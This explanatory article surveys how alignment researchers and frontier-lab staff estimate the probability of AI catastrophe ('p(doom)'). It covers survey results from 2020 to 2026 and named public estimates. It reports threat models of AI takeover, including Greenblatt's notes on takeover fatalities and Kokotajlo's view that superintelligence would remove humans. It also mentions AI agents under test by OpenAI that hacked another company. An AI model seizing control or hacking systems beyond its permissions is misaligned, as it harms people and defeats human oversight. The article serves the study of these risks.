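# How likely alignment researchers and frontier AI lab staff think an AI catastrophe is

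## What a p(doom) figure states, and who is asked for one

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The name borrows the notation P(X), which stands for the probability of an event X. People who work on AI safety exchange these figures in conversation, on forums and in surveys, and some employees of companies building the most capable AI systems have given theirs in public. The figures are subjective and express only how strongly the speaker believes something, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against, as a weather forecaster can check a 30% chance of rain against earlier days. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks who has given several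 such figures himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

P(doom) figures became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed part of the alarm to people understanding such numbers differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane or a drug. Some of the people most worried about AI also dislike the figures. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects that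 people in Silicon Valley trade them "a bit like baseball cards", when even 5% would more than justify shutting down the field. Other critics think the figures carry almost no information.

### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is probably a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement concerned with clear reasoning and, from early on, with risks from AI. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had "so consistently overestimated" p(doom), and suggested that some of them wanted attention. He was not thinking only of AI, since his examples included the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written of a probability of 0.5 in *Our Final Century*, and the politician Al Gore.

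The term narrowed to AI as forum members and AI researchers began using it. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and after Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern machine learning, began to warn publicly of the dangers. Some people still use the term in its wider sense and include nuclear war or climate change in the number they give.

### What a bare percentage leaves open

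*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) argues that people concerned about the risk should drop the term, in part because two people may use it to answer different questions. One may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five or ten years. The other may mean the chance that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), whenever that happens. Unless the speaker specifies these details, a listener has to guess what outcome the number refers to, by what deadline, what condition it assumes and whose judgement it reflects.

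Ambiguity about the outcome causes the most confusion. "Doom" may mean extinction, a takeover in which AI systems seize control from humans, or permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but irreversibly loses control over its future. A commenter under King's post imagined a conversation between Alice, who gives 90%, and Bob, who gives 5%. Both think disempowerment is very likely and neither expects AI to kill everyone, but Alice counts disempowerment as doom and Bob does not. They conclude that they disagree about the facts and never reach their real disagreement, which is whether disempowerment is an acceptable result of building AI. It is just as easy to miss a disagreement when two people give the same figure. A contributor to *Taboo P(doom)* describes two such people, one of whom expects AI to kill humans for their atoms while the other expects a slow loss of influence in which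 no one dies.

Press reports conflate outcomes in the same way. TechSpot quotes Hinton as giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives the same 10 to 20% as his probability of human extinction within three decades. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that does not specify an outcome.

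The period that a p(doom) covers varies from ten years to all of the future. Hubinger's figure covers the next decade, and survey questions often cover the period before 2100, while the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to King, means the chance that AI ever kills us. The choice of period can change how people's estimates compare. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given a p(doom) of about 12% and a probability of at least 9% for extinction by 2050. A LessWrong commenter who thought this overconfident put his own p(doom) at 60%, but his probability of extinction by 2050 at only 10%.

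A conditional estimate gives the probability of catastrophe under an assumption, such as that superintelligence gets built or that nobody makes a serious effort at prevention. When Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board in September 2026, he wrote that if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. This implies a high unconditional probability only for someone who also expects superintelligence to be built that way. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15%, allowing for the efforts people would actually make to prevent it, and at about 50% if they made none. He added that it was hard to say what "no effort" meant.

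Finally, a figure may reflect only the speaker's own reasoning, or it may also take account of what others think. Hinton has given both kinds. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but that he did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he arrived at 10 to 20%. The lower range is the better choice for someone who wants Hinton's best guess, but the higher figure is better for pooling the judgements of many experts, because if each expert has already moved towards the others, ten similar answers may rest on only two or three independent judgements.

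### One set of beliefs, three figures

An exchange from 2026 shows how much the choice of outcome alone can change the number. Under a post reporting a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, a reader asked Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety research group Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris instead gave his probability of AI takeover in that period, about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen to people afterwards.

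Greenblatt's estimates appear in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He defines takeover as the seizure of effectively all power by AIs that are acting egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls. He argues that if these AIs had no motive at all to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of rapid industrial expansion. But sparing people would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a slight motive might be enough. He thinks there is around a 70% chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

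After further adjustments, Greenblatt estimates that if AIs take over, there is a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself, which brings the chance of extinction to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of takeover cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. Across all takeover cases, expected deaths are around 50% of the people now alive.

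Multiplying these by Shlegeris's 35% gives the following:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within ten years | stated directly | 35% |
| Expected share of people now alive who die through takeover | 0.35 × 0.50 | about 17% |
| Human extinction through takeover | 0.35 × 0.25 | about 9% |

A journalist could print any of the three as Shlegeris's p(doom). The middle one is an average over futures in which nobody, some people or everybody dies, rather than the probability of a single event. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person alive today would die in this way. The 9% covers an unusually long period, because Greenblatt counts extinction at any time within 300 years of the takeover. The figure for the next ten years, which the reader originally asked about, could therefore be much lower. All three figures are approximate, because Shlegeris only "mostly"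 agreed, and they leave out any route to disaster other than takeover.

The result also depends heavily on a contestable estimate of how likely AIs are to care about humans. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes accepted the argument's structure but could not put the chance that AIs would care "even a little bit" above 10 to 15%. If AIs that don't care would kill everyone, as Greenblatt supposes, extinction is at least 85% likely after a takeover, and the same 35% chance of takeover gives about a 30% chance of extinction.

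### Christiano's breakdown of 2023

Christiano had tried to head off this kind of confusion three years earlier. In April 2023, in a post called "My views on 'doom'", he answered several versions of the question side by side. The full list, as Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduced it, runs as follows:

| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
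| AI takeover | 22% | 15% that AI systems built by humans take over; 7% that those systems do not, but smarter AI that they build later does |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

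None of the three totals is a probability of extinction. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, and about a third of the 46% involves neither a takeover nor mass death. The period he considered also starts when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, not on the day he wrote, so his 22% and Shlegeris's 35% cover different periods.

Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. He thought only the 15% figure related to his day job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. Headlines rarely include such caveats. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* drew on a podcast in which Christiano gave 10 to 20% for a takeover that left many or most humans dead. Another headline that spring gave his estimate as a 50%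 chance of "doom". Even a LessWrong reader with their own estimate (80 to 90%) replied that they had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than 50%.

The 2023 breakdown is now dated. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, and quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The quote includes no percentage, so it does not show how far any of the 2023 numbers has moved.

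### Who gives the figures

Published lists of p(doom) figures include estimates from prize-winning computer scientists, journalists, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission and at least one live streamer. Three groups are relevant to what people close to the technology believe.

Safety researchers include alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and people who study AI strategy, governance and evaluation with severe risks in mind. They work at universities, non-profit groups, government institutes and companies. Frontier lab staff work at companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They include capabilities staff, who mainly work on making models more capable. General machine-learning researchers publish in the main AI conferences and journals, and most do not work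 on safety. The usual source for their views is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run repeatedly.

Some safety researchers work at frontier labs. Hubinger works at Anthropic, for example, while Shlegeris and Greenblatt work at an independent organisation. A figure from Hubinger is therefore evidence about both alignment researchers and Anthropic's employees, though it is weak evidence of what the company's capabilities engineers think. Adding up the views of safety researchers and lab staff as though the two groups were separate would count some people twice.

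### Mean and median

Surveys usually summarize answers with the median (the middle answer when all are in order) or the mean (the sum of the answers divided by how many there are). For p(doom), the mean is often higher than the median because many respondents give low figures and a minority give very high ones. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19.6%. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 7.6% and the median would stay the same. In the February 2026 survey of safety leaders, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

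The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean reflects how extreme the high answers are, which is useful to someone who believes the worried minority might be right. But the mean of a small sample can depend on two or three people, and anyone who wants a more alarming or more soothing headline can choose between the mean and the median to get it. Comparing the mean of one survey with the median of another can make two groups seem to disagree even if they gave exactly the same answers.

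## Surveys of safety researchers

Few surveys have asked safety researchers from several organisations how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Two of them, from August 2020 and May 2021, predate ChatGPT and are now mostly of historical interest. The latest is from February 2026. Each survey's organisers chose whom to invite, and the largest sample has 75 people. The wording of the questions also matters a great deal. The two early surveys asked differently worded questions only nine months apart and produced medians of 10% and 30%.

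### August 2020: which catastrophe is most likely

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied (56%). Some of the researchers were independent, and the others worked at about a dozen organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI. OpenAI and DeepMind were not among these organisations.

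Clarke and his colleagues mainly wanted to know which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers found most plausible. Critics had challenged the original accounts by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the newer alternatives existed mostly as blog posts. The survey therefore told respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to give the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

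- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Influence-seeking AIs:** developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and once these are capable enough, humans go extinct or lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
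- **War:** developments in AI worsen a war between humans, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- **Misuse:** someone causes the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, outside a war of that kind.

A final option covered all other scenarios.

The median answer was 20% for "other scenarios" and between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, but individual answers varied widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The medians add up to at most 82.5%, although each person's probabilities should add up to 100%. This happens when each scenario has a few strong supporters and most other people think it unlikely.

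Respondents had little confidence in their answers. On a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair die), the median was 2. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI systems (the first three in the list) a combined 50%, leaving 50% for war, misuse and everything else. 69% said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and his colleagues warned that these respondents did not necessarily find the scenario less plausible in itself, because they may have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first.

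The three organisers published a shortened version of their results, which did not include an overall probability of catastrophe. One of them gave it in a comment under the 2021 survey. The median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% at any time and 5% in the next 50 years, and the means were 23% and 12%. The definition included catastrophes that AI did not directly cause, such as a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI, or a future in which people survived but used AI so badly that they fell far short of what was possible.

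Respondents also estimated the risk if people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or the rationalist community did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median estimate rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. If the same people answered both questions, they expected future work by these communities, to which many of them belonged, to lower the risk by about nine percentage points on average.

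Clarke and his colleagues said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again and advised readers to treat the findings as one piece of evidence among many.

### May 2021: the lost value of the future

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran his survey to test a prediction he had made in 2017 about what safety researchers believed. He decided to run it after quoting the prediction in an online discussion, where he criticised an analysis that gave a low probability to one class of AI risks.

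Between 3 and 26 May 2021, the survey reached about 117 people, of whom 44 answered (38%). Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy passed the survey on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. The total is approximate because some contacts could only estimate how many suitable people they had reached. At OpenAI, for instance, the survey went into a chat channel of 85 people with a request that only those working on such topics reply.

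The survey had two questions, both about how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of a particular cause. The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question and AI systems not doing what "the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the second.

Neither question mentions extinction, but it would count because it would destroy nearly all of the future's value. A future in which humanity survives, even comfortably, but permanently misses most of what it could have achieved would also count. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, said that the wording could describe either a future far better than the present that might have been "drastically better still" or one in which the world is destroyed. This person had tried to compromise between the two readings and would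 have given a lower number for destruction alone.

Bensinger also didn't specify how large a loss had to be to count as an existential catastrophe, because he thought most AI catastrophes would destroy so much value that the exact threshold wouldn't matter. He said he might include a number if he repeated the survey. In the discussion that followed, he said he would count the loss of 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach. A reader replied that the philosopher Toby Ord used "existential catastrophe" only where most of humanity's potential was gone.

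For the first question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our world with one as similar as possible, except that humanity put the equivalent of ten thousand leading researchers working together for 200 years into technical safety. A respondent who thought that even this would fail should therefore give a low answer to the first question and a high one to the second. One person gave 20% and 90% for roughly this reason, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 10% and 5%, because such a large effort might also fix coordination failures between people that have little to do with misaligned AI.

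The results, with quartiles calculated from the anonymised answers that Bensinger published, were:

| Cause of the loss | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little technical AI safety research | 20% | 30% | 10–50% | 2–98% |
| AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | 40% | 15–63% | 2–98% |

These figures exclude one person who gave ranges (10 to 50% for the first question and 10 to 90% for the second) and said their estimates were too unstable to be more precise. Of the remaining 43 respondents, nine gave 10% or less on the second question and nine gave 70% or more.

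Many respondents warned against reading much into their numbers. One who gave 68% and 63% said that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. Another gave 50% for the second question "off-the-cuff", but thought that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer was more like 15%. Bensinger also urged caution. He said that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that those who knew he considered the risk high might have adjusted their answers to suit him.

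### How the forecasts of the 2021 result fared

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10% to a permanent and drastic loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems. The first question in his survey was reasonably close to this claim. Among respondents who named one of those organisations as their affiliation and did technical or strategy research, 11 of 19 (58%) gave a probability above 10%. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) did. When he published the results, Bensinger acknowledged that he had overestimated how widely his colleagues shared his concern. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that he should have hedged the claim more when repeating it.

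Most other forecasters guessed too low. Bensinger had posted the questions before releasing the answers, and six people forecast the median for the first question. Five expected between 5% and 15%, and the sixth expected 64%. The actual median was 20%. Clarke, who had helped run the 2020 survey, gave the lowest forecasts, with 5% for both questions. Forecasts for the second question were closer on the whole. William Kiely predicted the median of 30% exactly, and Eli Lifland predicted 25%.

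Michael Aird, who kept a database of published estimates of existential risk, had forecast a median of 6% and a mean of 14% for the first question. The survey's results ranked roughly fourth highest when compared with about 15 earlier estimates in his database. This puzzled him because many of those estimates came from people at the organisations Bensinger had surveyed, and the average of 44 such people ought to fall near the middle.

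Bensinger suspected that optimists were more willing to publish a number. He argued that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank. There is a little evidence of such pressure. One participant in the 2020 survey recalled feeling odd about giving 65% where he expected many reputable colleagues to give only 10%, although he gave his real figures. But Aird pointed out that reluctance to speak publicly could not be the whole explanation, because earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2020 one, had also produced lower figures.

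### Why the 2020 and 2021 surveys differ

The difference between the two surveys is larger than their medians show, because the 2020 question was broader. It covered every route by which AI might cause a catastrophe, including war and misuse, while Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that fail to do what their deployers want. The narrower question should have produced the lower number, but its median was three times as high. Someone who gave the median answer to both relevant questions in 2020 would have put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 5% (half of 10%), compared with 30% in 2021.

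Clarke's team and Bensinger discussed possible reasons for the difference, including the number of respondents from MIRI. Of the respondents who named their employer, 5 of 27 worked there in 2021, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. But the responses Bensinger published show that this explains only a small part of the difference. Without the five people who said they worked at MIRI, the mean for his second question falls from 40% to 35%, and the median stays at 30%. Some of those who left their employer blank may also have worked at MIRI, so the effect could be somewhat larger.

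The rest of the sample also differed, and only four organisations received both surveys. The 2020 list had more small groups and more that did not focus mainly on advanced AI, while the 2021 list had OpenAI and DeepMind. Clarke's team looked for people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. Bensinger accepted anyone who researched long-term AI topics, and guessed that this brought in more people who worked on alignment but had spent little time on forecasting. It is unclear which of these differences would raise the estimates.

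The two surveys also collected answers differently. Bensinger's respondents could type in any probability, while those in 2020 chose from a list that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. The middle option was 20%, and a respondent might reasonably have concluded from the list that low answers were normal. The 2020 organiser noted that the descriptions of the outcome also sound different. Bensinger's wording, "the overall value of the future will be drastically less", is supposed to mean roughly the same as the 2020 survey's "existential catastrophe", but it seems easier to agree to. Some people in 2020 may also have read "catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition.

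Some of the gap could also be due to chance, because the samples were small and the answers varied widely. No one has asked one group both questions, or tried both answer formats on the same question, so it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed.

### Narrower surveys in 2023 and 2024

The highest figures from any of these surveys come from *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023), which covered 23 employees of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, in April 2023. Respondents first estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 70% and the mean 59%. A second question included other causes as well, such as people using AI to do harm, and the median rose to 80% and the mean to 71%. Nobody gave less than 10% to either question.

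Unusually, the mean here is below the median, because a minority of low answers pulled it down. The respondents' main complaint was that the questions gave no time frame. Sala suspected they were thinking of roughly this century. In their estimates, the employees also took into account whatever good they expected their own and others' safety work to do, so their estimates without that work would presumably have been even higher. Because 22 people at one company answered each question, the results show how far the views of a group of colleagues can be from those of the rest of the field, but give little indication of what the rest of the field thought.

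Interviews from around the same time give a better idea of why safety researchers disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were chosen partly for seniority and diversity of opinion, but nobody from MIRI was available. When asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe, many objected that the question was unhelpful, and many had little confidence in the number they gave. Seven accepted to some degree the standard account of how a catastrophe might happen, in which misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

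One of those two was Alex Turner, who thought that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people want. He could imagine an AI takeover, but only if a human asked for one. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1%. She was more worried that extreme inequality of wealth and power would become permanent, and put the chance of that at about 5%. Her p(doom) could therefore be about 1% or about 6%, depending on whether permanent inequality counts. Daniel Filan described a world in which AI systems run the economy and leave humans something like a wildlife reserve, perhaps the size of Australia. That would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

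Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, collected answers from about 125 alignment researchers, more than any of the surveys described above. The first result they listed was that respondents generally did not believe that current work was on track to solve alignment, or that existing research programmes covered the plausible approaches well. This view is a reason to give a high p(doom), but it does not imply any particular number. Someone who expects alignment research to fall short may still expect AI to stay controllable for other reasons, or expect governments to intervene.

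### February 2026: the Summit on Existential Security

The most recent figures come from a survey of attendees before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the Centre for Effective Altruism's small, invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers published answers from the 59 attendees who agreed to have them published, but gave no response rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

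Respondents answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median was 25% and the mean 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but a second group clustered at 50% and above, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

The question does not mention AI, so respondents could include other risks, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, and gave nuclear war as an example. Other answers and comments suggest that most attendees were thinking mainly of AI, but 25% is not strictly a p(doom), and the median for catastrophes caused by AI alone may be lower.

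"Disempowerment" caused more difficulty, because respondents disagreed about what it meant and whether it would be bad. One did not count a future in which humans "as they exist today" were gone but humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shared many of those values. A third put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. If so, part of this person's answer is not a probability of catastrophe. A fourth thought disempowerment could hardly be separated from extinction, because ceding control to AI would probably end in extinction.

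Some of the spread in the answers must come from these different readings, but attendees also disagreed about the facts. In memos written for the meeting, some said alignment could be solvable and developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if they were more capable.

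Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain little of the disagreement. The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates and, with 59 respondents, is hard to distinguish from zero. The 2100 deadline probably had little effect either, because every respondent's date for AGI was between 2027 and 2045.

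Attendees also said which problems should receive more or less of the community's resources. They leaned slightly towards less for misaligned AI takeover, while 43 of the 59 wanted more for preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for example by establishing a permanent authoritarian state. They did not necessarily think a misaligned takeover unlikely, because the question was about changes to current resources, and someone may rate a danger highly but think it already receives enough. The concern about humans seizing power makes the 25% harder to interpret, since a respondent could see permanent rule by a small group as disempowerment of nearly everyone, or decide that humanity was still in control because the rulers were human.

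The organisers warned that the sample was self-selected and probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved special attention. Several readers also complained that the people invited came disproportionately from one part of the field.

### Why the results do not form a trend

| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | 75 replies from 135 invited | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
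| Same survey | Same | Same | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 replies from about 117 invited | Drastic loss of future value from too little technical safety research | None | 20% | 30% |
| Same survey | Same | Drastic loss of future value because AI does not do what its deployers intend | None | 30% | 40% |
| Conjecture staff, April 2023 | 22 | Extinction or severe disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | None | 70% | 59% |
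| Same survey | 22 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, including misuse | None | 80% | 71% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 published | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

This table is not good evidence of whether safety researchers have become more or less worried as AI has advanced. The 25% from 2026 is higher than the 10% from 2020 but slightly lower than the 30% from 2021. Both comparisons mix different people, outcomes and deadlines, and the 2026 figure may include disasters unrelated to AI. The first two surveys took place within nine months of each other, yet their medians differ by 20 percentage points, more than either differs from the 2026 figure. That gap came mostly or entirely from who answered and how the organisers asked.

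The wide spread of opinion is more consistent across surveys. In 2021, a quarter of respondents answered Bensinger's second question with 15% or less, and a quarter answered with 63% or more. In 2026, the corresponding figures were 14% and 50%. Even among people who had chosen to work on these risks, some thought a catastrophe was very unlikely and others thought it was very likely. Finding out whether the field has become more or less worried would require asking similar groups of researchers the same question every few years.

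## Estimates that frontier lab staff have given in public

Some current and former staff of frontier labs have publicly estimated the probability of doom. A few have done so more than once, so readers can see whether their estimates have changed. Surveys don't allow this because they publish answers without names. The people who gave public estimates are not a representative sample. Each spoke because an interviewer asked or because they wanted the public to hear, and each decided what to count as doom. The table lists the main figures by date, with the speaker's position at the time.

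| Speaker | Date | Figure | Outcome, deadline and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | May 2011 | 5–50% | Usually repeated as a bare p(doom) |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | December 2021 | 10–20% | Expected loss of humanity's potential through misaligned AI; no deadline or condition |
| Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI | By March 2023 | 2% | Usually repeated as a bare p(doom) |
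| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover; no fixed date |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | July 2023 | 10–90% | Usually repeated as a bare p(doom) |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Above zero | "Worth researching really carefully" |
| Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | April 2025 | 70–80% | Usually repeated as a bare p(doom) |
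| David Duvenaud, formerly of Anthropic | April 2025 | 85% | Usually repeated as a bare p(doom) |
| Ben Mann, co-founder of Anthropic | July 2025 | 0–10% | Usually repeated as a bare p(doom) |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no deadline |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | October 2025 | Above zero | "Big enough to take seriously" |
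| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Irreversible loss of control within one year and within three |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction; no deadline |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | September and October 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction, if someone creates superintelligence |
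| Scott Aaronson, formerly of OpenAI | October 2026 | 5–50% | Humans doom themselves in any way in which AI plays a causal part |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover, if developers take the fastest route |

The lowest number comes from LeCun, who was at Meta when he gave it, and the highest from Duvenaud, a professor in Toronto who had led a safety team at Anthropic. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He expects AI takeover and human extinction by default, because a superintelligent AI could pursue its goals better without humans around.

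The two figures do not show that Amodei is more worried than Mann, even though both men helped found the same company and gave their figures within two months of each other. Most readers see Mann's range without a definition of the outcome it covers, and Amodei did not specify an outcome. Schwartz, in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, restated Amodei's answer as a future that is "75% brilliant and 25% broken", which excludes any outcome in between.

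Altman and Hassabis have said only that the risk is not zero. LeCun's figure is not zero either, so their answers commit them to little beyond taking the problem seriously. Leike's range of 10–90% is almost as broad, and mainly shows that he thought confidence in either direction was a mistake.

### How lists of the figures mislead

Most people see these numbers in lists that leave out the context. Legg gave his range in May 2011, in a question-and-answer session on LessWrong. That was about a year after he co-founded DeepMind and six years before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A popular online table dates his range to 23 May 2025, the day someone retrieved the old page. Anyone comparing Legg with Amodei or Altman in that table would assume that all three were looking at AI systems of the same generation.

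The same table lists Leike as an Anthropic researcher, but he was leading alignment work at OpenAI when he gave his range, so a reader using the table to compare employers would attribute his estimate to the wrong company. The table lists Amodei's estimate as 10–25% with the date of his Axios interview, but the interview's headline gives only the 25% figure.

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, is also listed at 10–90%. In the 2022 post behind that entry, he supposed that somebody would develop transformative AI very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for people who were confident that AI takeover would or would not follow, meaning anyone above 90% or below 10%. The range is what he considered reasonable under that assumption, and listing it as his own estimate is misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists him at 50%,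 with the caveat that he was answering "a somewhat related question".

Lists also leave out anyone who has never given a number. The Astral Codex Ten list made nearly everyone except Eliezer Yudkowsky look as if they were at 50% or below. Its author said this impression was false, and that he had trouble thinking of other pessimists who were both well known and on record with a figure. Less pessimistic views stated without a percentage rarely appear in lists either. For example, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he takes catastrophic misalignment seriously but finds no existing argument strong enough to make him expect it by default.

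### The statements of September 2026

Three of the entries above date from the same month, two of them from consecutive days. Earlier, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in early September that it was a time for "extreme caution".

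On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He is one of the few people in this record who came from capabilities work. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", though he thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes better than OpenAI's.

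Coxon gave no probability. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that he heard executives and senior researchers privately express a fear that they toned down for the press. "Could" is compatible with a 1% chance as well as a 50% chance. He was also describing what his colleagues think, which nobody outside the companies can check.

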